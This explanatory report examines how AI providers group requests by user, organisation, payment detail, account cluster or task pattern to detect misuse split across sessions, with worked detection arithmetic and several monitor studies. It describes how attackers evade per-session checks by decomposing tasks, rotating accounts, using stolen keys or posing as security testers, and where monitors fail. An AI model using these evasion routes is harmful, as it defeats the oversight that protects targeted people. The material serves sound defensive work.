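# Choosing the unit of aggregation for detecting distributed AI misuse

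## What is a unit of aggregation, and why does the choice matter?

Providers, the companies that run AI models as a service, monitor how people use them and act against fraud, hacking and other harm. Much of this monitoring scores one conversation at a time. Distributed misuse gets past it because someone spreads one harmful effort over several sessions or accounts, and each part looks ordinary. To catch such an effort, a provider has to combine evidence from many records before it decides anything, so it must choose which records to group together. That group is the unit of aggregation. It may be one user's activity, a whole organisation's, everything behind one payment card, a cluster of accounts under common control, or all the requests that resemble parts of one task.

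Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its software split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The plan stayed in the attackers' software, which also collected the results across sessions.

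The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them, so it worked out the unit of aggregation after detection. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe the case as one that Anthropic solved by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic itself was less specific and did not publish how many accounts the group held or what linked them.

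Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the method has spread to every class of attacker the company's investigators looked into, from state services to lone individuals. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, found in August 2026 that criminals were splitting risky work across sessions and files.

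### The five units and two ways to get them wrong

Placing records in a unit usually involves linking, or inferring that two accounts or two requests belong to the same person or group. Linking can produce a false split, which divides one actor's activity among several units, or a false merge, which combines unrelated people's activity in one unit. Both errors can occur with any type of unit, though the causes differ.

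| Unit | Records that the provider adds together | Common cause of a false split | Common cause of a false merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Everything under one user ID | One person holds several accounts | Several people share a login |
| Customer organisation | Everything that a business and its own users send under its contract | One actor registers several businesses | A large firm has thousands of unrelated staff or customers |
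| Shared payment detail or device | Every account behind the same card or machine | One actor pays in more than one way | A family or an office shares a card |
| Sybil cluster | Accounts that pose as separate people but that one actor runs | The provider misses some of the links | Strangers happen to behave alike |
| Task signature | Requests that share a recurring pattern of content or purpose, whoever sent them | Parts of one task look too different to match | Many people do similar honest work |

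The provider already has user IDs, contracts and card numbers in its records, so it can aggregate by them without guesswork, although each may represent more or fewer people than it expects. It has to infer Sybil clusters and task signatures, and what each of these includes changes whenever the provider changes its rule for judging two accounts or two requests alike.

A request belongs to several units at once, and a provider can keep a running total for each. Investigators often use one kind of link to confirm another. For example, when Anthropic investigated a group of accounts that were covertly harvesting its models' answers, it cited their identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing together.

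Widening the unit can help considerably. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested detectors on attacks spread over many sessions. Judging each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, while combining sessions by user ID caught 75.0%. But their simulated attacker used only one user ID. They suggest payment instruments, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses as links that are harder to spread across accounts, but leave open which of these would work against an attacker who adapts. The widest unit is still not the safest, as simple arithmetic shows.

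### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector gives each request a suspicion score, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests score 0 on average and attack requests score 0.5. The two distributions overlap so much that a single score is almost useless for telling them apart.

The provider adds up the scores in a unit of *n* requests and divides the total by √*n*. The sum of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of √*n*, so without this division a large unit would reach high totals by chance alone. For harmless units of any size, the standardised total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The provider flags a unit when its standardised total exceeds 3.1, which happens to about 1 harmless unit in 1,000.

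Now let an attacker send 64 requests.

When all 64 are in one unit, the total averages 64 × 0.5 = 32. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a standardised average of 4. The threshold of 3.1 is 0.9 standard deviations below that average. About 82% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the provider catches the attack about 82% of the time.

**If the attack is split evenly over 16 units,** each unit holds 4 attack requests, whose total averages 2. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 1, which is 2.1 standard deviations below the threshold, so any one unit has only about a 1.8% chance of crossing it. The chance that all 16 stay below it is 0.982¹⁶, or about 0.75, which leaves about a 25% chance of at least one flag.

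**Merging the 64 requests with 192 harmless ones** creates a unit of 256. The harmless requests add 0 on average, so the total still averages 32, but the provider now divides it by √256 = 16, so the score averages 2. The threshold is 1.1 standard deviations above that, and the chance of a flag falls to about 14%.

| Arrangement | Requests per unit | Standardised average | Chance of a flag, per unit | Chance of at least one flag |
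|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 64 | 4 | 82% | 82% |
| Split over 16 units | 4 | 1 | 1.8% | 25% |
| Merged with 192 harmless requests | 256 | 2 | 14% | 14% |

All three rows follow from one formula, in which a unit with *k* attack requests among *n* has a standardised average of 0.5*k*/√*n*. Splitting the attack into four equal parts halves that figure, and so does placing it in a unit four times as large. But the split attack gives the provider four chances to flag something, so the probability of at least one flag is about 44%, against 14% for the merged attack. A flag on a fragment is worth less, though, because in the 16-way split it exposes one account with four requests and leaves fifteen others running.

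The extra chances also produce more false flags. If the threshold falsely flags one harmless unit in 1,000, then 64 million harmless requests produce about 1,000 false flags in units of 64 (a million units) and about 16,000 in units of four (16 million units). Merging into units of 256 reduces the count to about 250. But if each of those units combines four customers, the flags still affect about 1,000 customers, and flagging a unit that contains an attacker also flags three innocent customers.

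Real scores are harder to work with than these, because a person's requests resemble each other and some honest people have high averages. A security tester whose daily work scores 0.5 per request would trip this detector 82% of the time after 64 requests, as often as the attacker. This is a problem because the operators in the 2025 espionage case got Claude's cooperation by claiming to work for security firms. Adding up scores strengthens a weak signal whatever its source, so it cannot by itself separate a criminal from a professional who does similar things with permission.

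The rule for combining sessions also matters. Isak and Dressman's detector lists the components of a known attack that a user has obtained. Harmless sessions add nothing to this list, whereas they would dilute an average. With such a list, a false merge can instead cause a false alarm, because four strangers who have each obtained one innocent component can together look like an attack that nobody is carrying out.

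### Why rare misuse makes small error rates expensive

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector catches, which is 82% for the undivided attack above. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, set at about 0.1% in the example. Whether that rate is negligible depends on how many harmless cases there are for each harmful one.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions that leave ten records each. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 20 real ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Improving a detector's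 recall hardly helps. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

The same calculation applies to AI accounts. Suppose a provider has a million harmless users and 100 attackers, each of whom sends the example's 64 requests from one account. The detector flags about 82 attackers and 1,000 harmless users, so roughly one flag in 13 is correct. If each attacker splits the work over 16 accounts, the provider can expect to flag about 29 attack accounts and the same 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 36 is correct. False splits therefore make each flag less reliable, as well as hiding attackers.

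How to interpret a measured rate depends on the unit in which it is counted. Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor, which judges a request together with earlier requests, in this case from any account. They hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, their monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. The best conventional monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the stateful monitor's recall was above 80%, at a somewhat higher false-positive rate.

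The gain is real, but the two rates count different things. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something. A rate of 1.47% across 27,200 harmless conversations is about 400 interrupted ones. If the errors were independent, a harmless user who held 50 conversations would have about an even chance of at least one refusal. A rate per conversation is comparable with a rate per user or per organisation only after this kind of conversion. One attack conversation in a hundred is also almost certainly far more than a large provider sees in practice.

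Providers already ban enough accounts for such errors to add up. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for January to June 2025. Appeals are a poor measure of mistakes, since some guilty users appeal and some innocent users don't. But if even 1% of those bans were mistaken, about 6,900 accounts would have been wrongly closed in six months. Where a provider bans by organisation or payment card, each mistake can cut off several people.

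### Adding up, sanctioning and naming

It is easy to talk as if choosing a unit settled the whole matter. In fact a provider answers three questions, and the right unit for one may be wrong for another:

- Whose evidence does it add up?
- Whom does it sanction, by a warning, a block or a ban?
- Whom does it name as responsible?

Reviews, bans and public accusations call for different amounts of proof. A wrong total does limited harm if it only sends a case to a reviewer. A wrong ban takes away a service that someone's work may depend on, and a wrong public accusation is even harder to undo.

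Anthropic's 2026 cases show that the best unit for detecting misuse can differ greatly from the best unit for enforcement or for assigning responsibility. In one case, investigators found a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account behind it was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had drafted the application in about an hour. Combining the account's whole history would have been a false merge, because it would have attributed everyone else's requests to that customer and made an hour of work hard to find among days of unrelated traffic. Closing the account still makes sense, because it shuts down the relay. But only the one customer is responsible for the application, and an account-level record does not identify that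 customer.

Stolen credentials are another reason the questions can have different answers. A business's software accesses a model with an API key, a secret code that the provider also uses to determine whom to bill. In spring 2026 someone attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from other customers. The attacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners, so any total by user or organisation would have implicated the victims of the theft. The right response is to revoke the key without blaming its owner.

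One operator used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personas across a network of more than 20 dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while the apps advertised their members as human. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion service, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange. It was visible only in the operation as a whole, from how it advertised and charged. Anthropic also acted against the whole operation, banning its throwaway organisations and the accounts of the operator's employees. It takes the same approach to proxy networks, where it tries to attribute the accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

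A provider can also build the separation into the detector. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, do this for manipulated product reviews. Their method starts with only the spread of ratings that a product received in some period. It measures how far that spread departs from the usual one and subtracts the departure that chance alone would produce. The method identifies who posted only after this figure is fixed, and then adds up, for each account, the figures for the periods in which it took part. Guo and colleagues stress that a high figure does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility.

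Their experiments support this caution. They planted manipulated ratings in historical Amazon reviews and varied only how often the same accounts reappeared. When accounts did not recur enough, the method ranked them no better than chance, even when the ratings were plainly distorted. With more reuse, it ranked a manipulating account above a comparison account in about 80% of pairs. That is accurate enough to decide which accounts an investigator should look at next, but it would be reckless to ban accounts on that basis, because the method still gets about one pair in five wrong.

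## What can be detected by adding up one user's activity?

Providers usually start with the user account for practical reasons. Every request carries the account's ID, so one database query retrieves a month of someone's sessions. If the combined activity looks bad, the provider can suspend the account.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers read the flagged material together with any relevant behaviour over time. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", notes that give ChatGPT safety-relevant context from a user's earlier conversations to consider when replying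 in later ones. An error in such a note may make a reply overcautious, which does far less damage than a mistaken ban.

The crudest way to add up an account's activity is to flag the user as soon as any one session trips a detector. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activations while the model works. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but at that rate a programmer would have about a 43% chance of a false flag over 100 sessions if the errors were independent. Flagging users on a single session also does nothing against distributed misuse, so researchers have built detectors that combine weak evidence from many sessions.

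### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

In 2025, several of the researchers behind the 2026 stateful monitor tested a detector that watches one user at a time. They started with difficult questions, mostly in biology, that leading models consistently refuse, and with questions that the models answer. A language model broke these into smaller, innocent-looking questions. The detector had to tell the fragments of refused questions from those of permitted ones.

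They measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 8B, a small classifier from Meta, scored only 0.60 on single fragments. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised that to 0.76. The same training procedure gave 0.89 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to answer the whole harmful question at once, so splitting a question makes it harder to detect.

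The researchers then added a memory for each user, called a buffer:

1. The tuned classifier scores every prompt for harm.
2. The buffer keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a judge model reads the buffer from the most to the least suspicious entry and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. After a harmful label, the provider refuses the user's further requests.

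With Llama-3-70B, a much larger Meta model, as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the tuned small classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The large model was better at judging a user's prompts together, although it was worse at judging them one by one. Recognising a common purpose behind 30 questions may take a more capable model. The small model may also have gained less because the researchers had tuned it on single prompts, not lists.

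The buffer keeps a user's highest-scoring prompts so that ordinary requests don't displace earlier evidence of misuse. They soon would if a judge read only the user's last few dozen requests.

This protection is limited by the classifier's accuracy. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful fragment 24% of the time. Among 125 harmless prompts like those in the test, about 30 would on average outrank a given fragment, enough to fill the 30-prompt buffer. Some fragments score well above average and would stay in the buffer. Requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas would also displace fragments less often than the test's harmless prompts, which were technical questions in the same fields. But a working biologist's account is full of such technical questions, so the buffer is least able to separate honest work from an attack in that kind of account.

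When the researchers set the buffer to catch 90% of harmful cases, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flags were wrong. Precision stayed in that range whether one prompt in 10 or one in 4,000 was harmful. This stability may be an artefact of the test. Users in the main test had between 10 and 400 prompts each. If these figures come from the same histories, most users labelled harmful at the one-in-4,000 rate had sent no harmful prompt, and the precision largely reflects how many users in the test were labelled harmful.

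A longer memory doesn't solve the problem. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested detection on 26 attacks spread over many sessions, after a language model had reworded the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, caught 14 attacks when it judged each session alone, 13 when it read the complete log, and 19 when it read only a ranked buffer of 50 entries. Even the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so nothing was cut off. With the harmless material included in the complete log, the model missed six attacks that it had caught in single sessions.

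The ranked buffer also did better on innocent traffic. Out of 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks, the model wrongly flagged nine when given each session separately, seven when given the complete log and three when given the buffer. These numbers are small and come from one model family, but they suggest that a provider gains more by selecting the model's input than by adding to it.

### Recording what a user has obtained

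Any ranked buffer selects which items to keep early on, so it may drop one that looks harmless but becomes significant when combined with another that the same person obtains weeks later. Isak and Dressman designed their detector, Magnet, to avoid this early selection. It records what the model produced for users and ignores what they say about their purpose. Isak and Dressman argue that a finished output is harder to disguise than a request, which anyone can present as coursework.

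There is reason to look across a user's sessions, because splitting an attack among them can raise its success rate. In 1,080 runs with nine models, the average success rate of simulated attacks was 18.7% when one prompt contained all the subtasks, 26% when the subtasks came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase.

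Magnet depends on a list that experts write in advance. For each type of attack, they set out the components that it requires. Call the full list of components *C*. After each session *j*, a language model reads the assistant's replies, without the user's prompts, and returns a vector *v<sub>j</sub>* with one entry for each component in *C*. An entry is 1 if the session produced that component and 0 if it did not. The user's inventory *V* after *J* sessions is

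*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *v*<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ *v<sub>J</sub>*

where ∨ means "or", applied entry by entry: a component is in the inventory if at least one session produced it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any listed attack.

Suppose a harmful whole needs three components, A, B and C.

| Session | Components produced | *v<sub>j</sub>* for (A, B, C) | Inventory *V* so far |
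|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | None | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | A again, and C | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 4 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The harmless session and the second copy of A don't change the inventory. It would also be the same if the sessions came in a different order or months apart. A reviewer also gets a readable explanation, such as "this user has two of the three components", which is easier to check than a score alone.

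The choice of fraction determines how early Magnet flags a user. If it requires all three components, it flags the user after session 4, when there is nothing left to prevent. If two are enough, it flags the user after session 3, but it also flags honest people who happen to need A and C. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only when its first flag falls between an AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. None of the 17 monitor set-ups tested did well by this standard on split tasks, even within a single conversation. Isak and Dressman scored whole scenarios as caught or missed, so their results don't show how much harm Magnet would prevent.

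They compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from simulated attacks that had failed. One detector judged each session alone. Another, adapted from Azarafrooz's buffer, kept only the 20 messages in a user's history that were most similar to descriptions of known attacks. The third was Magnet. Their main measure was F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever precision or recall is low.

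| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (implied by the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The set was balanced, and the percentages convert to whole numbers of scenarios if it held 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If so, judging sessions alone caught 75 attacks and raised three false flags, the compressed history caught 121 and raised seven, and Magnet caught 126 and raised six. Adding up by user therefore caught around 50 more attacks with three or four more false flags, which is a large gain. Magnet caught five more attacks than the compressed history and raised one fewer false flag, which is too small a difference to show that its method of adding up is better.

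Magnet's precision would be far below 95% in real traffic, because harmful cases made up half of the test scenarios but are much rarer in practice. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason. Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Six false flags are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be half or double that. Even at half the rate, Magnet's output would only be a list of accounts for closer review.

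Isak and Dressman also padded the activity with harmless everyday ChatGPT conversations, which made little difference to any of the detectors. Such conversations rarely look like components of an attack, whereas the harmless prompts in the 30-prompt buffer came from the same technical fields as the harmful ones. This may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Repetition did more damage. On a sample of 100 attacks, the researchers copied the messages of one session up to 25 times. The compressed history's recall varied erratically between 59% and 71% for up to 15 copies, then fell to 44% at 20 and 43% at 25, as duplicates filled more of its 20 places. Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%. In principle, copies cannot change a union, so some of that variation must come from the sampling of attacks or from the language model that fills in the vectors, which can produce different vectors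 for the same session. Errors in the vectors carry through to the inventory even if the formula is sound.

The inventory only grows, which is a weakness of the formula itself that these tests barely examined. If each of an honest developer's sessions has a 1% chance of producing A, and independently the same chance for B and for C, the probability that all three are in the inventory is below 0.1% after ten sessions, about 25% after 100, and about 86% after 300. A provider could let old entries expire, but that would also help a patient attacker. It could also use components that rarely occur in honest work, if the attack has any. Isak and Dressman suggest keeping evidence about intent as a separate signal that a provider can combine with the inventory, which would help with professionals who have permission to build what is on the list.

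The evidence for Magnet is also narrow. Isak and Dressman studied two harms, phishing and improvised incendiary devices, and counted an attack as successful once it met half of a list of equally weighted criteria. They describe both the threshold and the weights as conventions. Because experts write the list of components, Magnet can detect only attacks that someone has already broken down into parts. It would work best against a familiar scheme with a few distinctive parts.

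### When one account is not one actor

Both detectors assume that everything an attacker does appears under one user ID. OpenAI reported a serious failure of that assumption in February 2026, after a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company had banned her, but she evaded the ban with a second account. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it already had a system for detecting banned users who return, including people banned for violating its policy on violent activities. It still found the second account only after her name became public.

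This is a clear example of a false split. OpenAI treated one person as two users even though it had an earlier account, a reason to watch for its owner, and a system built to do so. A failure rate can't be calculated from one case, but this one shows why the rate is hard to measure. OpenAI found the link through a name that the police had announced, and providers never get that kind of outside confirmation for most returning users.

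Splitting the work between accounts affects the two detectors differently. In the three-component example, if one account obtains A, another B and another C, each inventory holds only one of the three components and Magnet flags nobody. If the inventories are perfectly accurate, there is no chance of a single fragment crossing the threshold by luck, as there was in the earlier arithmetic with suspicion scores. Lowering the requirement to two components would catch a split over two accounts, because one of them must hold two, but it would also flag more honest users. The 30-prompt buffer degrades more gradually, because each account still holds some suspicious prompts for the judge to read, though there are fewer of them and they show less of the common purpose.

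A false merge occurs when colleagues share a login or a thief takes over an account, because everyone's components then go into one inventory.

Sanctions face the same difficulty, because switching off an account stops a person only if that person cannot easily get another. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can block one of the business's users by end-user identifier, a code the business sends with each request to show which user made it. But *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for these businesses, says that such blocks work only if the business stops blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI's enforcement then depends on how carefully another company checks its sign-ups.

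The 30-prompt buffer's designers accept that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, so they suggest making accounts harder to replace. Opening a new one already takes time and may require a different payment or verification method. Providers could add stronger identity or payment checks, perhaps drawing on the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. Moving between accounts may also leave unusual traces that a provider can look for. The designers did not test any of these measures, and the identity and payment checks would apply to every customer, not only to suspects.

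Isak and Dressman would replace the user ID with one of the links they list as harder to spread across accounts, such as a payment instrument. Magnet's formula can stay as it is, because it takes the union over whatever sessions the provider assigns to one entity. The change would reunite components that an attacker had scattered across accounts, but it would risk wrongly merging more unrelated users. Brown and colleagues drop the identifier and cluster similar requests from any account.

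Whichever identifier a provider uses to group activity, it can't see what a user does on other companies' models. Isak and Dressman sent all the subtasks of an attack to models from a single family, and they expect that an attacker who used a different company's model for each part would do better. Each provider would then have only a fraction of the attack in its logs, even with a complete record of the attacker's account. They see this as a reason to monitor entities across providers, which no single company can do with its own logs.

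## When should the customer organisation be the unit?

Many people who use an AI model have no account with its provider. They use a product that another business has built on the model, such as a tutoring app or a bank's help desk, and that business sends their requests under its own API key. One key may carry requests from a single team of programmers, from thousands of customers, or from a reseller that serves other businesses.

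### Small teams and large platforms

Adding up by organisation works best against colleagues who divide a harmful job among themselves. If four employees of a front company send 16 attack requests each, the detector from the worked example has a 44% chance of raising at least one flag when it totals each user separately, and an 82% chance when it totals the whole organisation.

The advantage shrinks as other staff in the organisation add harmless requests. With about 50 of these, the organisation total does no better than the four separate totals. If the organisation sends 6,400 requests in all, the chance of a flag drops to about 0.35%, compared with 0.1% for an organisation with no misuse.

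A list of components such as Isak and Dressman's has the opposite problem, because it only grows. At the rates assumed earlier, 300 honest sessions would probably complete it. A platform with a thousand users can run that many in a morning, so nearly every large platform would look like an attacker.

Many large platforms have an attacker among their users. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a platform with 10,000 users has about a 63% chance of including at least one. An alarm about the whole platform would often be correct, but the provider could not act on it fairly without knowing which user to stop. To identify that user, the provider needs a smaller unit of aggregation, and it depends on the platform to supply one.

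### End-user identifiers

OpenAI calls its end-user identifier a "safety identifier", and the business must keep it the same for each person. It replaced an earlier field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the identifier by hashing a username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same random-looking string, so OpenAI can group one person's requests without receiving the username or address itself.

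Identifiers are optional, and one person can have several. A business can send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, but someone who returns in a new session then looks like a new user. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's text, image and voice interfaces, so a business that forgets to pass the same value to each one splits its own users. If two businesses hash their internal customer numbers, a person who uses both has two unrelated identifiers. Identifiers therefore rarely help to connect one organisation with another, although they can divide the traffic within one.

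OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the entire organisation if the business has sent no user identifiers. If the business has sent one for each user, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. A business that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

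OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, which currently describes user-level restrictions for suspicious biological and chemical activity, is stricter. When an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. For a single suspected user, it may first hold back the reply while it runs more checks. In a high-confidence case, it blocks the user's identifier completely and, according to the current guide, "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

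That block permanently disables the code, but the business can restore the person's service by issuing a new one. It might do so because it believes the customer is innocent or because it is complicit in the customer's misuse, and OpenAI's logs would look the same in both cases. Microsoft's healthcare agent service instead lets the business look up blocked users and unblock them itself, according to Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring*.

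Other providers give the business more or less of the work:

- **Anthropic** accepts an optional `user_id` with each request. In the documentation for its programming library, Anthropic asks for an opaque code with no name, email address or phone number, and explains that it may use the code to help detect abuse.
- **Microsoft** returns the results to the business. In 2025 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft describes a dashboard that gives each user an abuse score from 0 to 1, provided that the business sends user codes and sets up a database for the results. Microsoft advises checking the scores against other evidence, and the business then decides whether to slow down or suspend anyone.
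- **Google** directs its sanctions at the customer. In its abuse-monitoring rules for cloud customers, Google describes no end-user identifier, and serious or repeated abuse can cost a customer its other Google Cloud services as well as the model. On the Gemini API, Google's direct service for developers, the steps in Google's *Abuse monitoring* start more gently, with an email and then temporary limits.

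### Why organisations share the blame

The provider has to trust the business to assign the codes properly. A careless business might send one code for everybody, which makes all its customers look like a single user, or a new code with every request, which prevents a user-level detector from combining a user's requests. A complicit business can do either on purpose, and an illicit proxy network has a strong incentive to, because it resells access while hiding who its customers are.

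When the whole organisation is liable, a business that keeps giving offenders new user identifiers puts its own service at risk. OpenAI warns that a business can lose all its access after repeated violations, even if it sends identifiers. Liability also gives honest businesses a reason to send reliable identifiers and check who signs up. OpenAI suggests requiring users to log in and, for more protection, to provide a credit card or ID card.

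Suspending a customer organisation also cuts off its innocent users. If one of a platform's 10,000 users is an offender, suspending the platform cuts off 9,999 people who did nothing wrong, and a mistaken suspension cuts off all 10,000 for no benefit. How often this happens depends partly on the thresholds, which OpenAI does not give in either guide. A growing platform will eventually cross a threshold set as a fixed number of suspicious requests, but if the threshold is a share of traffic, one offender on a large platform can go undetected.

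The warning period may be a better test of the business than any threshold. An honest business can use the week to find the offender and close the account, while a complicit one will let the activity continue or move it to new codes. A provider could also check the codes without knowing who the users are. Real customers come back, so if nearly all of a product's codes appear only once, the business is probably not identifying its users properly. It would be even more suspicious if a blocked user's work resumed under a new code soon after the block.

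### When the provider keeps no text

All of this assumes the provider can look back at earlier requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business traffic for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. These customers take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

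OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that, before August 2026, its safety systems for these customers judged each interaction alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the questions may point to a cyberattack.

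A provider can still keep some totals for customers with zero retention. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds apply to these customers, and it can restrict one identifier or the whole organisation, so it must keep some count of what its classifiers have flagged. Counting flags catches people whose individual requests look suspicious, but it misses distributed misuse. Isak and Dressman's inventory might do better, because a provider could fill in a session's ones and zeros when the session ends and then delete the text. But the provider could not search old sessions for a newly discovered kind of attack, and a reviewer would have no text to read.

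Keeping only flagged text has the same weakness, because if every fragment of an attack passes the classifier, none of them is logged. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows traffic that a classifier has flagged to be stored for up to 30 days. Google's rules for its ordinary models also allow it to log prompts only after its classifiers find something suspicious.

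Anthropic decided in June 2026 that it needed the full text, so it requires at least 30 days' retention on every platform for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Axios reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and presented its own approach as a way to keep offering zero retention.

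The two companies have since arrived at similar designs, in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software reads it there. OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What the provider's systems can combine | Who receives an alert |
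|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | Full text of earlier requests | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody at OpenAI | Flags on single requests | OpenAI, as a limited signal |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Full text of related requests | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
| Anthropic, standard rule for its strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud platform, at least 30 days | Full text of earlier requests | Anthropic or the cloud platform |
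| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Full text in a rolling window | The customer |

Sending alerts to the customer suits a bank, whose security team can quickly find out whether an employee is misusing their account or someone has stolen their password. It would work poorly for a front company, because the offender would receive the alert. OpenAI has some protection against this because it can act on the category and severity, though its staff cannot read the text behind them. Storing each customer's text separately also makes the organisation the largest unit over which a provider can easily total activity. To find an attacker who works through three businesses, a provider would have to search three separately controlled stores.

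Anthropic is introducing its new system in phases from autumn 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use its strongest generally available models with zero retention, in most cases only for their own internal applications. Restricting this to internal use is sensible because a company knows its staff better than a public app knows its users. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic, but they cannot replace a search of stored text across sessions.

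### Cloud platforms and gateways

A business can also rent a model through a cloud company, and then the model's maker may see nothing. Until June 2026, companies whose models ran on AWS's Bedrock never saw customers' prompts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under AWS's *Data retention*, customers using Claude Fable 5 at first had to share their text with Anthropic, which some called a deal-breaker. In newer documentation, AWS treats that option as legacy and offers another, in which its own staff review the content and the model's maker receives none of it.

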